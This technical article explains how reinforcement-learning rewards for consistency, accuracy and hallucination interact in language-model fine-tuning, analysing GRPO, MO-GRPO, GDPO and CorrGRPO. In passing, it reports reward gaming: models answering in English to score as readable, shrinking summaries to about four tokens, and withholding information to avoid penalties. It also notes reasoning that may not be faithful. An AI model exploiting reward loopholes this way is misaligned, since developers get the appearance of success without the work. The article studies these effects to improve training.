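# Trade-offs between logical consistency and other objectives when language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning

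## What consistency, hallucination and reward mean in fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model by scoring the model's answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can reward correct answers, claims that a source supports, answers that agree with one another, or several of these at once. A model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another, partly because these qualities overlap less than they seem to.

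*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. One of those answers has to be wrong. If another model answered "false" to the first question and "true" to the second, a check for contradictions would find nothing, even though both answers would be wrong.

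### Kinds of consistency

Logical consistency is the absence of contradiction among a model's statements, within one answer or across related questions. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2025 and finds many narrow definitions of "consistency", some of which contradict each other. A few kinds of consistency come up often.

Negation consistency is the most basic kind. Exactly one of a statement and its negation must be true, so the albatross answers violate it. Negated questions are also hard by themselves. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), the base model Llama-3.1 chose the right answer on 95.5% of affirmative prompts but only 54.6% of negated ones.

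Implication consistency concerns rules of the form "if p, then q". For example, a model that answers that a material is iron should not also answer that it isn't metal. Transitivity consistency chains two such rules. Macaw, a question-answering model, violated this when it answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?".

A slightly different kind of consistency is agreement across paraphrases, which means giving the same content whenever two prompts mean the same thing. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, gives the example of a banking assistant that might give one set of instructions for "How do I close my savings account?" and another when the customer asks how to shut the account down. Both sets could be right,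 so a model can fail this test without contradicting itself. The researchers studied systems that look up documents before answering, where a new wording may fetch different documents. Even when they held the documents fixed, LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers did not fully agree. A second model rated those answers 88.5% consistent on TriviaQA and 68.2% consistent on Natural Questions, where answers run to several sentences.

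Reasoning–answer consistency is agreement between the conclusion of a model's written reasoning and its final answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) illustrates a failure with a response that first identifies an artifact as a bronze *zun* but gives "bronze *ding*" as its final answer. The paper counts two claims as a contradiction only if both still stand at the end, so a model that withdraws its first idea for a better one has not contradicted itself. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the same failure as "think–answer mismatch".

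A model can pass this last test and fail the others. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately asked the reverse. The model correctly answered no to the first question by comparing the hemispheres. It also answered no to the second, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Its reasoning matches its answer each time, but the two answers cannot both be right. Over 200 samples of each question, the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

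The study covered 4,834 such pairs and 15 models. It counted a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least half and the errors followed the model's general lean towards yes or no. By this strict measure, the share of pairs counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues were studying faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Comparing the reasoning with the answer cannot establish faithfulness, because a model may write a coherent argument for a conclusion it was going to give anyway.

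### Why a consistent model can be wrong

The albatross pair has four possible outcomes.

| "Is an albatross an organism?" | "Is an albatross not an organism?" | Contradiction | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | 1 |
| true | false | no | 2 |
| false | true | no | 0 |
| false | false | yes | 1 |

Exactly one answer in a contradictory pair is correct. Removing the contradiction makes both answers correct or both wrong, and either outcome satisfies the demand for consistency.

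Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, met this problem when they designed a training loss from logical rules. (They used ordinary gradient training on the loss, without reinforcement learning.) Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let $p_1$ be the model's probability that a daffodil is a flower and $p_2$ its probability that a daffodil is mortal. The only violation is "flower but not mortal", so the model satisfies the rule with probability

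$$1 - p_1(1 - p_2),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this quantity. The loss reaches zero when $p_2 = 1$. It also reaches zero when $p_1 = 0$, that is, when the model denies that a daffodil is a flower. The remedy was to attach known facts to the rules. Once training takes it as given that a daffodil is a flower, the quantity to maximise becomes $p_1 p_2$, and only the true combination will do.

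With the facts attached, consistency and correctness rose together. On facts about entities that the training had not covered, the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed truths and false alarms, rose from 0.81 to 0.96. The share of applicable rules that it respected rose from 0.83 to 0.99. The model was small (770 million parameters) and the facts were simple ones about a limited set of entities, so the result doesn't show that consistency and correctness usually improve together.

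The link between accuracy and consistency depends on the kind of question. If every question has one short right answer, a model that is always right is also consistent. When questions call for long answers and several different replies may be valid, a model can be accurate but inconsistent, or it can be consistent only because it gives the same wrong or empty reply to every paraphrase of a question.

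### Hallucination against a source and against the world

A hallucination is a claim that is false or that the source supplied to the model does not support. A claim can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document in the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the document. A model can also faithfully repeat a document's mistake. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition therefore determines what a benchmark measures. The choice matters just as much for rewards, because a reward for agreement with the document would penalize the correct founding date.

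*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the prompt ("intrinsic") or with the training data ("extrinsic"), whether or not the output is true. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and, after the Paris games, it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. This is a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer matches the training data. A confident description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist is a hallucination. Under the broader definition both count, so hallucination rates from different studies are comparable only when the definitions match.

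Many papers on summarisation use "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the source document, which is a matter of hallucination rather than logical consistency. A model can hallucinate without ever contradicting itself, for example by describing the same imaginary bookstore in the same words every time.

A model can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining prevents false claims without adding any knowledge.

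### How reinforcement learning changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce example answers. Much of the work on consistency rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems.

Training begins with a prompt. The policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, produces a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. Each rollout $i$ then receives a reward $r_i$, either from a fixed rule, such as whether the final number is right, or from a second model that grades responses. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which expresses how much better the rollout scored than its group:

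$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four rollouts answer a question and only one is correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much weight each question gets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the other responses to the same prompt, so a mediocre answer is strongly reinforced if the rest are worse. If all four rollouts score the same, none is above the mean and the model learns almost nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however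 many of them were wrong.

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. In its compact form, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the rollout under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1.

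The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a copy from before the reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets its strength (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). PPO, an older method, commonly subtracted this penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it separate, so the advantages compare only the rewards. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the penalty to keep a model's answers from becoming generic as it learns to vary them less. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory.

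The reward can combine several scores, called reward components, such as one for correctness and one for consistency. GRPO needs a single number per rollout, so developers have to decide how much each component counts.

### Scoring several outputs together

Ordinary training objectives score each prompt separately and add up the scores. This is enough when the grader has an answer key, because a model that answers both albatross questions correctly is also consistent. Without a key, a grader who reads only one reply can't tell whether it contradicts another, so the replies have to be scored together.

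Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put this in general form. They take a set of related inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, sample an output $y_i$ for each, and apply a consistency function $\phi$ to the whole collection. In its simplest version,

$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big] - 1.$$

$R$ is a relation among the inputs, and $S$ is the relation that should hold among the outputs if $R$ holds. The bracket equals 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails, so $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent set and −1 for an inconsistent one. For paraphrases, $R$ is "these prompts mean the same" and $S$ is "these answers are equivalent". In the albatross example, $R$ is "these statements contradict each other" and $S$ is "the verdicts on them are opposite". So $\phi$ is −1 for both inconsistent rows of the table above and 0 for the other two, including the row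 with no correct answer.

For that reason among others, Pres and colleagues do not propose to maximise $\phi$ alone. One of their formulations, the soft constraint, adds it to an ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, such as the likelihood of known good answers:

$$\max_\theta\ \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n}\sim p_\theta}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big]\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the ordinary objective may fall in exchange for one unit of consistency. The ordinary term also discourages empty forms of consistency, such as answers so cautious that they contradict nothing.

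*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* shows what this looks like inside GRPO. The model answers each of $n$ paraphrases $g$ times. The consistency reward for a rollout is its average similarity to all the rollouts for the other paraphrases, where similarity means overlapping words and short phrases. With five paraphrases and six rollouts each, that comes to 720 comparisons for a single question, so the researchers compare random subsets instead. Where a correct answer is available they use a weighted sum,

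$$r^{\text{final}} = \alpha\, r^{\text{cons}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{Acc},$$

with $\mathrm{Acc}$ measuring overlap with that answer. For open-ended questions they drop the accuracy component, and only agreement earns reward.

### What counts as a trade-off

A trade-off between two objectives occurs when training improves a model on one and worsens it on the other, compared with the same starting model. If one trained model is more consistent but less accurate than another, and both are more consistent and more accurate than the starting model, then neither training run involved a trade-off, and the developer is choosing between two improvements.

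The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A model short of the frontier could still improve on one objective without getting worse on another. In practice, researchers can only plot the best results from the training runs they have tried, and a better method may improve on those results.

Some conflicts are unavoidable. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that any computable model must err on some input. The proof pairs each model with a different input and defines the true answer to that input as something other than the model's output, so every model is wrong at least once. This argument is sound but has little bearing on everyday questions, because it defines the truth so as to make the models wrong, and it counts a refusal as an error. Their result on undecidable problems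 is more relevant. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running, so a model asked such questions must sometimes either answer falsely or abstain. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Kalai and Vempala (2024) found a similar statistical limit. For certain classes of facts, a calibrated model, whose probabilities match the actual frequencies, must hallucinate at some minimum rate.

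Logical consistency can conflict with correctness when a model has to guess, but not when it has learned the answers, because true statements never contradict one another. Suppose a model has learned that exactly one of three people wrote a certain book, assigns each the same probability, and is asked about each in turn. Answering "no" every time contradicts what it has learned but always gets two of the three questions right. Naming one author and ruling out the other two is consistent, but it gets all three right a third of the time and only one right otherwise, an average of about 1.67. Unless the model may abstain, consistency lowers the average in this example by a third of a correct answer.

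Other losses are side effects that better training would remove. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained against hallucination learned to put less information in their answers, since leaving out a claim avoids the risk of getting it wrong. The researchers added countermeasures to balance accuracy against response quality. They also trained models to refuse unanswerable questions and found no harm to performance on other tasks. Grading can also create this kind of loss. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining, and a different scoring rule would remove that incentive.

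If revising the reward removes a loss but keeps the gain, the loss was a side effect. A loss that persists after several attempts to remove it is weaker evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, because researchers may not have found the right method yet.

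## How several rewards are combined into one training signal

Developers usually combine reward components by adding them up with weights. If $r_c$ is a rollout's reward for consistency and $r_f$ its reward for factual accuracy, the combined reward is

$$R = w_c r_c + w_f r_f.$$

Although $R$ increases with both $r_c$ and $r_f$, training on it can lower $r_f$, because a large gain in $r_c$ can offset the loss. Whether this happens depends on how the two rewards vary together across the model's own responses.

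### When a weighted sum lowers accuracy

Imagine a training step that can set the probability of every response freely but pays a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that the best such step multiplies each response's probability by an exponential factor:

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta R(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,e^{\eta R(y')}}.$$

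Here $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of response $y$ to a given prompt, $\eta$ is the step size, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update makes responses with a high $R$ more likely and the others less likely.

The effect on accuracy is the derivative of the expected $r_f$ with respect to $\eta$. The derivative of $\pi_\eta(y)$ is $\pi_\eta(y)\,(R(y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[R])$, so

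$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r_f] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[r_f R] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r_f]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[R] = \operatorname{Cov}_\eta(r_f, R).$$

At the start of the step $\eta$ is 0 and the covariance is the one under the current policy. Substituting the weighted sum for $R$ gives

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r_f]\right|_{\eta=0} = w_c \operatorname{Cov}(r_f, r_c) + w_f \operatorname{Var}(r_f).$$

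Accuracy initially falls when this quantity is negative. The variance term can't be negative, so any drop must come from the covariance term, which is negative when the model's more consistent responses tend to be its less accurate ones. This can happen, for instance, when a model is most self-consistent about things it has got wrong. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to show how a proxy score can rise while the true value falls. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives an exact version for a step of any size, in which the total change in a reward equals its covariance with the normalised weight $e^{\eta R}/\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta R}]$.

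Suppose $\operatorname{Var}(r_f) = 0.04$, $\operatorname{Cov}(r_f, r_c) = -0.06$ and both weights are 1. The derivative is $-0.06 + 0.04 = -0.02$, so accuracy falls. Accuracy rises only if $0.04\,w_f > 0.06\,w_c$, so $w_f$ must be more than 1.5 times $w_c$.

A policy with two possible responses can produce these figures. It gives half its probability to a response that scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.2 for consistency, and half to one that scores 0.3 for accuracy and 0.8 for consistency. The totals are 0.9 and 1.1, so training favours the less accurate response. After a step with $\eta = 1$, the less accurate response has a probability of 0.55, and expected accuracy has fallen from 0.50 to 0.48. Lu and Jiang analyse a two-response case of this kind and show that accuracy keeps falling with every further step, which in this example would bring it down to 0.3.

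With two opposed responses, one reward has to fall whatever the weights. With more varied responses, some weights can improve both. In the example, $\operatorname{Var}(r_c)$ is 0.09. Suppose it were 0.16 and the covariance stayed at −0.06, so that part of the variation in consistency was unrelated to accuracy. The initial change in consistency would be $0.16\,w_c - 0.06\,w_f$, which is positive as long as $w_f$ is below about 2.67 times $w_c$. Any $w_f$ between 1.5 and 2.67 times $w_c$ would then improve both rewards at first. For two rewards that both vary, such a range exists unless their correlation is exactly −1. In this idealised setting, nearly every initial loss of accuracy could therefore be avoided by choosing different weights.

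### Why one reward can have opposite effects on two models

The variance and covariance in this calculation describe a model's current responses, so they can differ between models trained with the same reward functions. Suppose a second model also has $\operatorname{Var}(r_f) = 0.04$, but its covariance is +0.02 because its consistent answers tend to be correct. With the same rewards and equal weights, the derivative is +0.06 and accuracy rises. The covariance also changes as training changes the responses, so accuracy can rise at first and fall later. Some methods adjust the weights during training for this reason.

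Lu and Jiang found that interference between rewards depended strongly on the model. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using ten different ways of combining the rewards. They counted a run as "interference" if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of the 30 runs, and 18 of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum caused interference. The objective that fell was always accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, 21 runs showed interference, again nearly all on the Qwen2.5 models.

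With the plain weighted sum of all three rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's accuracy fell from its peak but still ended 0.34 above its initial value. This final accuracy was 0.359, compared with 0.535 when the model was trained on accuracy alone.

A negative covariance between an objective's reward and the total reward explained some of the declines, but not all. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness covaried negatively with the total reward for 42% of the training prompts and ended 0.04 below where it started, while obedience to explicit constraints rose by 0.19. But accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 although almost no prompt had a negative covariance. In a summarisation task, coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as faithfulness to it rose, and only about 2% of prompts had a negative covariance. The model avoided unsupported claims by shortening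 its summaries from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4.

Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the fact that the law describes a single update. That can't be the whole explanation, because a run is a sequence of updates, and if each one raises accuracy slightly, accuracy should rise over the run. Something the idealised update leaves out must be responsible.

The most important omission is that responses share parameters. The exponential formula adjusts the probability of each response separately, whereas real training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and these affect every response to every prompt. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the gradient that such training follows: the average, over sampled responses, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Write $g_c$ and $g_f$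 for this gradient when the reward is $r_c$ or $r_f$ alone. A small step along the combined gradient changes expected accuracy in proportion to

$$g_f \cdot (w_c g_c + w_f g_f) = w_c\, g_f \cdot g_c + w_f \lVert g_f \rVert^2.$$

The form is the same as before, with inner products of gradients in place of the covariance and the variance. The inner product of two rewards' gradients can differ in sign from their covariance. Rewards might be uncorrelated across the answers to any one prompt and still conflict, for example because both depend on parameters that control answer length. An update made for one prompt also changes the answers to others. Comparing gradients isn't a complete test either, since Lu and Jiang saw interference even when the gradients did not strongly conflict. A negative covariance is a reason to expect conflict between the rewards, but conflict is still possible when the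 covariance is positive.

### How a reward's scale decides its influence

Equal weights do not give two rewards equal influence if one varies much more than the other. Suppose the consistency reward is a pass-or-fail check that the model passes 80% of the time, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.4. The accuracy reward averages over many claims in a long answer and has a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is

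$$0.4^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.1625,$$

and the standard deviation of the sum is about 0.403. The correlation of the consistency reward with the sum is $0.4/0.403$, or about 0.99. For the accuracy reward it is $0.05/0.403$, or about 0.12. Ranking rollouts by their total is therefore almost the same as ranking them by consistency. The accuracy reward would need a weight eight times as large to have the same influence.

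Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general result for GRPO. In the limit of a large group, the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \operatorname{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of $R_i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. GRPO's own normalisation doesn't help, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a shared number leave correlations as they were.

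Low influence alone only slows learning. In the example, the covariance of accuracy with the total is 0.0025, so accuracy still rises, just very little. But it takes much less conflict to push it down. With equal weights, the condition for a fall in accuracy becomes

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_f, r_c) < -\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_c},$$

which here is a correlation below −0.125. If the two rewards had the same standard deviation, no correlation short of −1 would be enough.

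### What GRPO's normalisation discards

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When there are several rewards, one side effect is that a rollout can get the same advantage for earning one reward as for earning two. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are the same. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. Dividing by the number of rollouts gives −1 and 1 in both cases.) A rollout that is consistent and correct therefore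 gets no more reinforcement than one that is only consistent, if the other rollout in the group is neither.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO's advantage depends on a rollout's rewards only through their weighted sum when the other rollouts in the group are held fixed. With equal weights, a consistent wrong answer and an inconsistent right one therefore get the same advantage. This is not necessarily a fault, since a developer who weights the rewards equally is treating those two answers as equally good. The loss of information in the example of 0 and 1 against 0 and 2 is harder to defend, because the second gap is twice the first in the developer's own total.

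Opposed rewards cause a different problem, because GRPO can magnify the small difference left between their totals. In the earlier two-response example, the totals were 0.9 and 1.1 because the gain in consistency almost cancelled the loss in accuracy. A group containing one rollout of each kind has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so after division the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, the same as for a larger gap. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that negative covariance can in this way turn noise into disproportionately large advantages.

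Even a tiny weight gives no protection when the other reward is constant. If every rollout answers a question wrongly, all of them have the same $r_f$, and the total for rollout $i$ is a constant plus $w_c r_{c,i}$. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w_c$:

$$A_i = \frac{w_c\,(r_{c,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_c))}{w_c \operatorname{std}(r_c)} = \frac{r_{c,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_c)}{\operatorname{std}(r_c)}.$$

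When the rollouts for a question are all right or all wrong, the weight of a consistency reward would cancel out under GRPO, so a weight of 0.01 would have the same effect as a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this cancellation for agents that earned an auxiliary reward while failing their task. Training collapsed every time, even when the coefficient was varied over a tenfold range.

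Leaving out the division would fix all three problems. The totals 0 and 1 would give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, the totals 0 and 2 would give −1 and 1, and small weights would stay small. However, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation sets a suitable step size for each question, because a question's reward variance indicates how sharply its gradient changes. Under the paper's assumptions, this makes training converge faster.

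### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO keep the division but apply it to each reward before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

MO-GRPO and GDPO are almost the same, except that GDPO allows weights other than 1 and adds a normalisation step. After summing the weighted rewards, it normalises the sums again across the whole training batch, so that advantages do not grow as developers add rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

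In the example with totals of 0 and 1, one reward differs between the rollouts and contributes −0.71 and 0.71, while the other contributes nothing. With totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 and 0.71, so the advantages before the batch step are −1.41 and 1.41, and earning both rewards now counts twice as much as earning one.

Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can also distinguish rollouts with equal totals. Suppose one of four rollouts is accurate but inconsistent, two are consistent but inaccurate, and one is neither. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives the accurate one 0.63 and the consistent ones 0.37, because accuracy is rarer in this group. Separate normalisation doesn't help when one reward is exactly 1 minus the other, because with equal weights the two sets of advantages cancel when added. This happens with three rollouts whose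 rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that every total is 1. Liu and colleagues mention this as a case where GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but that is true only of each reward taken alone.

Normalisation also helps meet the covariance condition when there are two rewards. Both then have a variance of 1, so the covariance of either one with their sum is $1 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This covariance is never negative. In the example with variances of 0.16 and 0.04, normalising has the same effect as setting $w_f$ to twice $w_c$, which is within the range of 1.5 to 2.67 that improves both rewards. With three or more rewards, the covariance can be negative. For example, if accuracy has a correlation of −0.6 with each of two other rewards, its covariance with the sum is $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$. A non-negative covariance also does not rule out conflicts that arise through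 shared parameters.

If a reward barely varies within a group, dividing by its small standard deviation enlarges whatever variation there is, including a grader's random errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO's normalisation, the noise in a question's gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. The proof concerns a single reward, but MO-GRPO and GDPO perform the same division for each reward separately, so an accuracy score that differs by 0.01 between rollouts would count as much as a consistency score that differs by 0.5.

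### MO-GRPO in experiments

Ichihara and colleagues first used an artificial task of choosing among 50 options, scored by three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the noisiest reward but learned the other two slowly or not at all. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the rewards' standard deviation, had the same problem. MO-GRPO improved all three rewards.

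They then trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT, which compares the output with a reference translation) and one for readability. The readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Readability rose partly because the model answered in English, and a text without Japanese characters contains no difficult Japanese words. With MO-GRPO, readability ended at 0.69 and accuracy at 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the starting model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO model's.

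Translation into Chinese showed the same pattern. Llama's share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. But adding a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language was enough to bring GRPO's share down to 1.2%. With this penalty, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's 71.5% of the time and MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time. Most of the original gap between the two methods came from an obvious loophole in the reward. In another comparison, scaling the rewards with fixed statistics computed in advance also prevented the problem, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than normalising within each group.

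MO-GRPO did least well where the rewards directly opposed each other. On general instructions, one reward came from a model that tends to score longer answers higher, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. With Qwen2.5-3B, MO-GRPO moved the first score from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised the first to 5.81 but lowered the second to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the starting model as the right outcome here, although the developer could have had that outcome without training. They acknowledge that equal weights may be wrong when objectives differ in importance, such as safety and style. They did not test real tasks with three or more objectives.

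### GDPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, Qwen2.5 models learned to call external software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, with improvements of 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. On the smaller model, GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. Because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, we can't tell from this experiment whether GDPO corrected the difference in scale or the loss of information in the (0, 1) and (0, 2) example.

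The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, were as follows.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
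| | over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO reduced the trade-off but did not remove it, because it was better than GRPO on both measures for all three models but still less accurate than the starting model each time. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the 15 cases, less accurate in four, and tied in one, so its advantage was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests.

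Both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped during those steps. The model learned to satisfy the easier reward first. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the length limit, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

Changing the reward worked better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. Training with GDPO then raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 57.7% and cut the share of answers over the length limit from 85.6% to 12.3%. Accuracy also rose on the other four benchmarks. GRPO with the same reward reached only 53.3% on AIME. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the reward design and was not an inevitable result of shortening answers.

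The covariance condition shows why this kind of reward helps. If $r_f$ is 0 or 1 and the model earns $r_c$ only when it is correct, the second reward becomes $r_f r_c$, and

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_f,\, r_f r_c) = \mathbb{E}[r_f r_c]\,(1 - \mathbb{E}[r_f]).$$

This can't be negative unless $r_c$ is. A developer could condition a consistency reward in the same way, but only for questions with known answers.

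In the third task, programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B earned rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

Another group used GDPO to train an image generator, with a reward closer to factual accuracy. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined a checklist score for whether the image matches the prompt with a score for how much people would like it. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

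### CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's summed reward and change only the number that divides it. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, including each part's covariance with itself. GRPO's denominator is the square root of that sum, so a reward on a large scale can dominate it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{lm}$, which have no scale:

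$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}.$$

Rewards that rise and fall together make the denominator in CorrGRPO larger. Hu and colleagues intend this, because counting the same reward twice should not double the advantage. CorrGRPO therefore gives the totals 0 and 1 the same advantages as the totals 0 and 2, just as GRPO does. With two rollouts, two rewards that agree look the same as one reward counted twice, but GDPO counts them as two successes.

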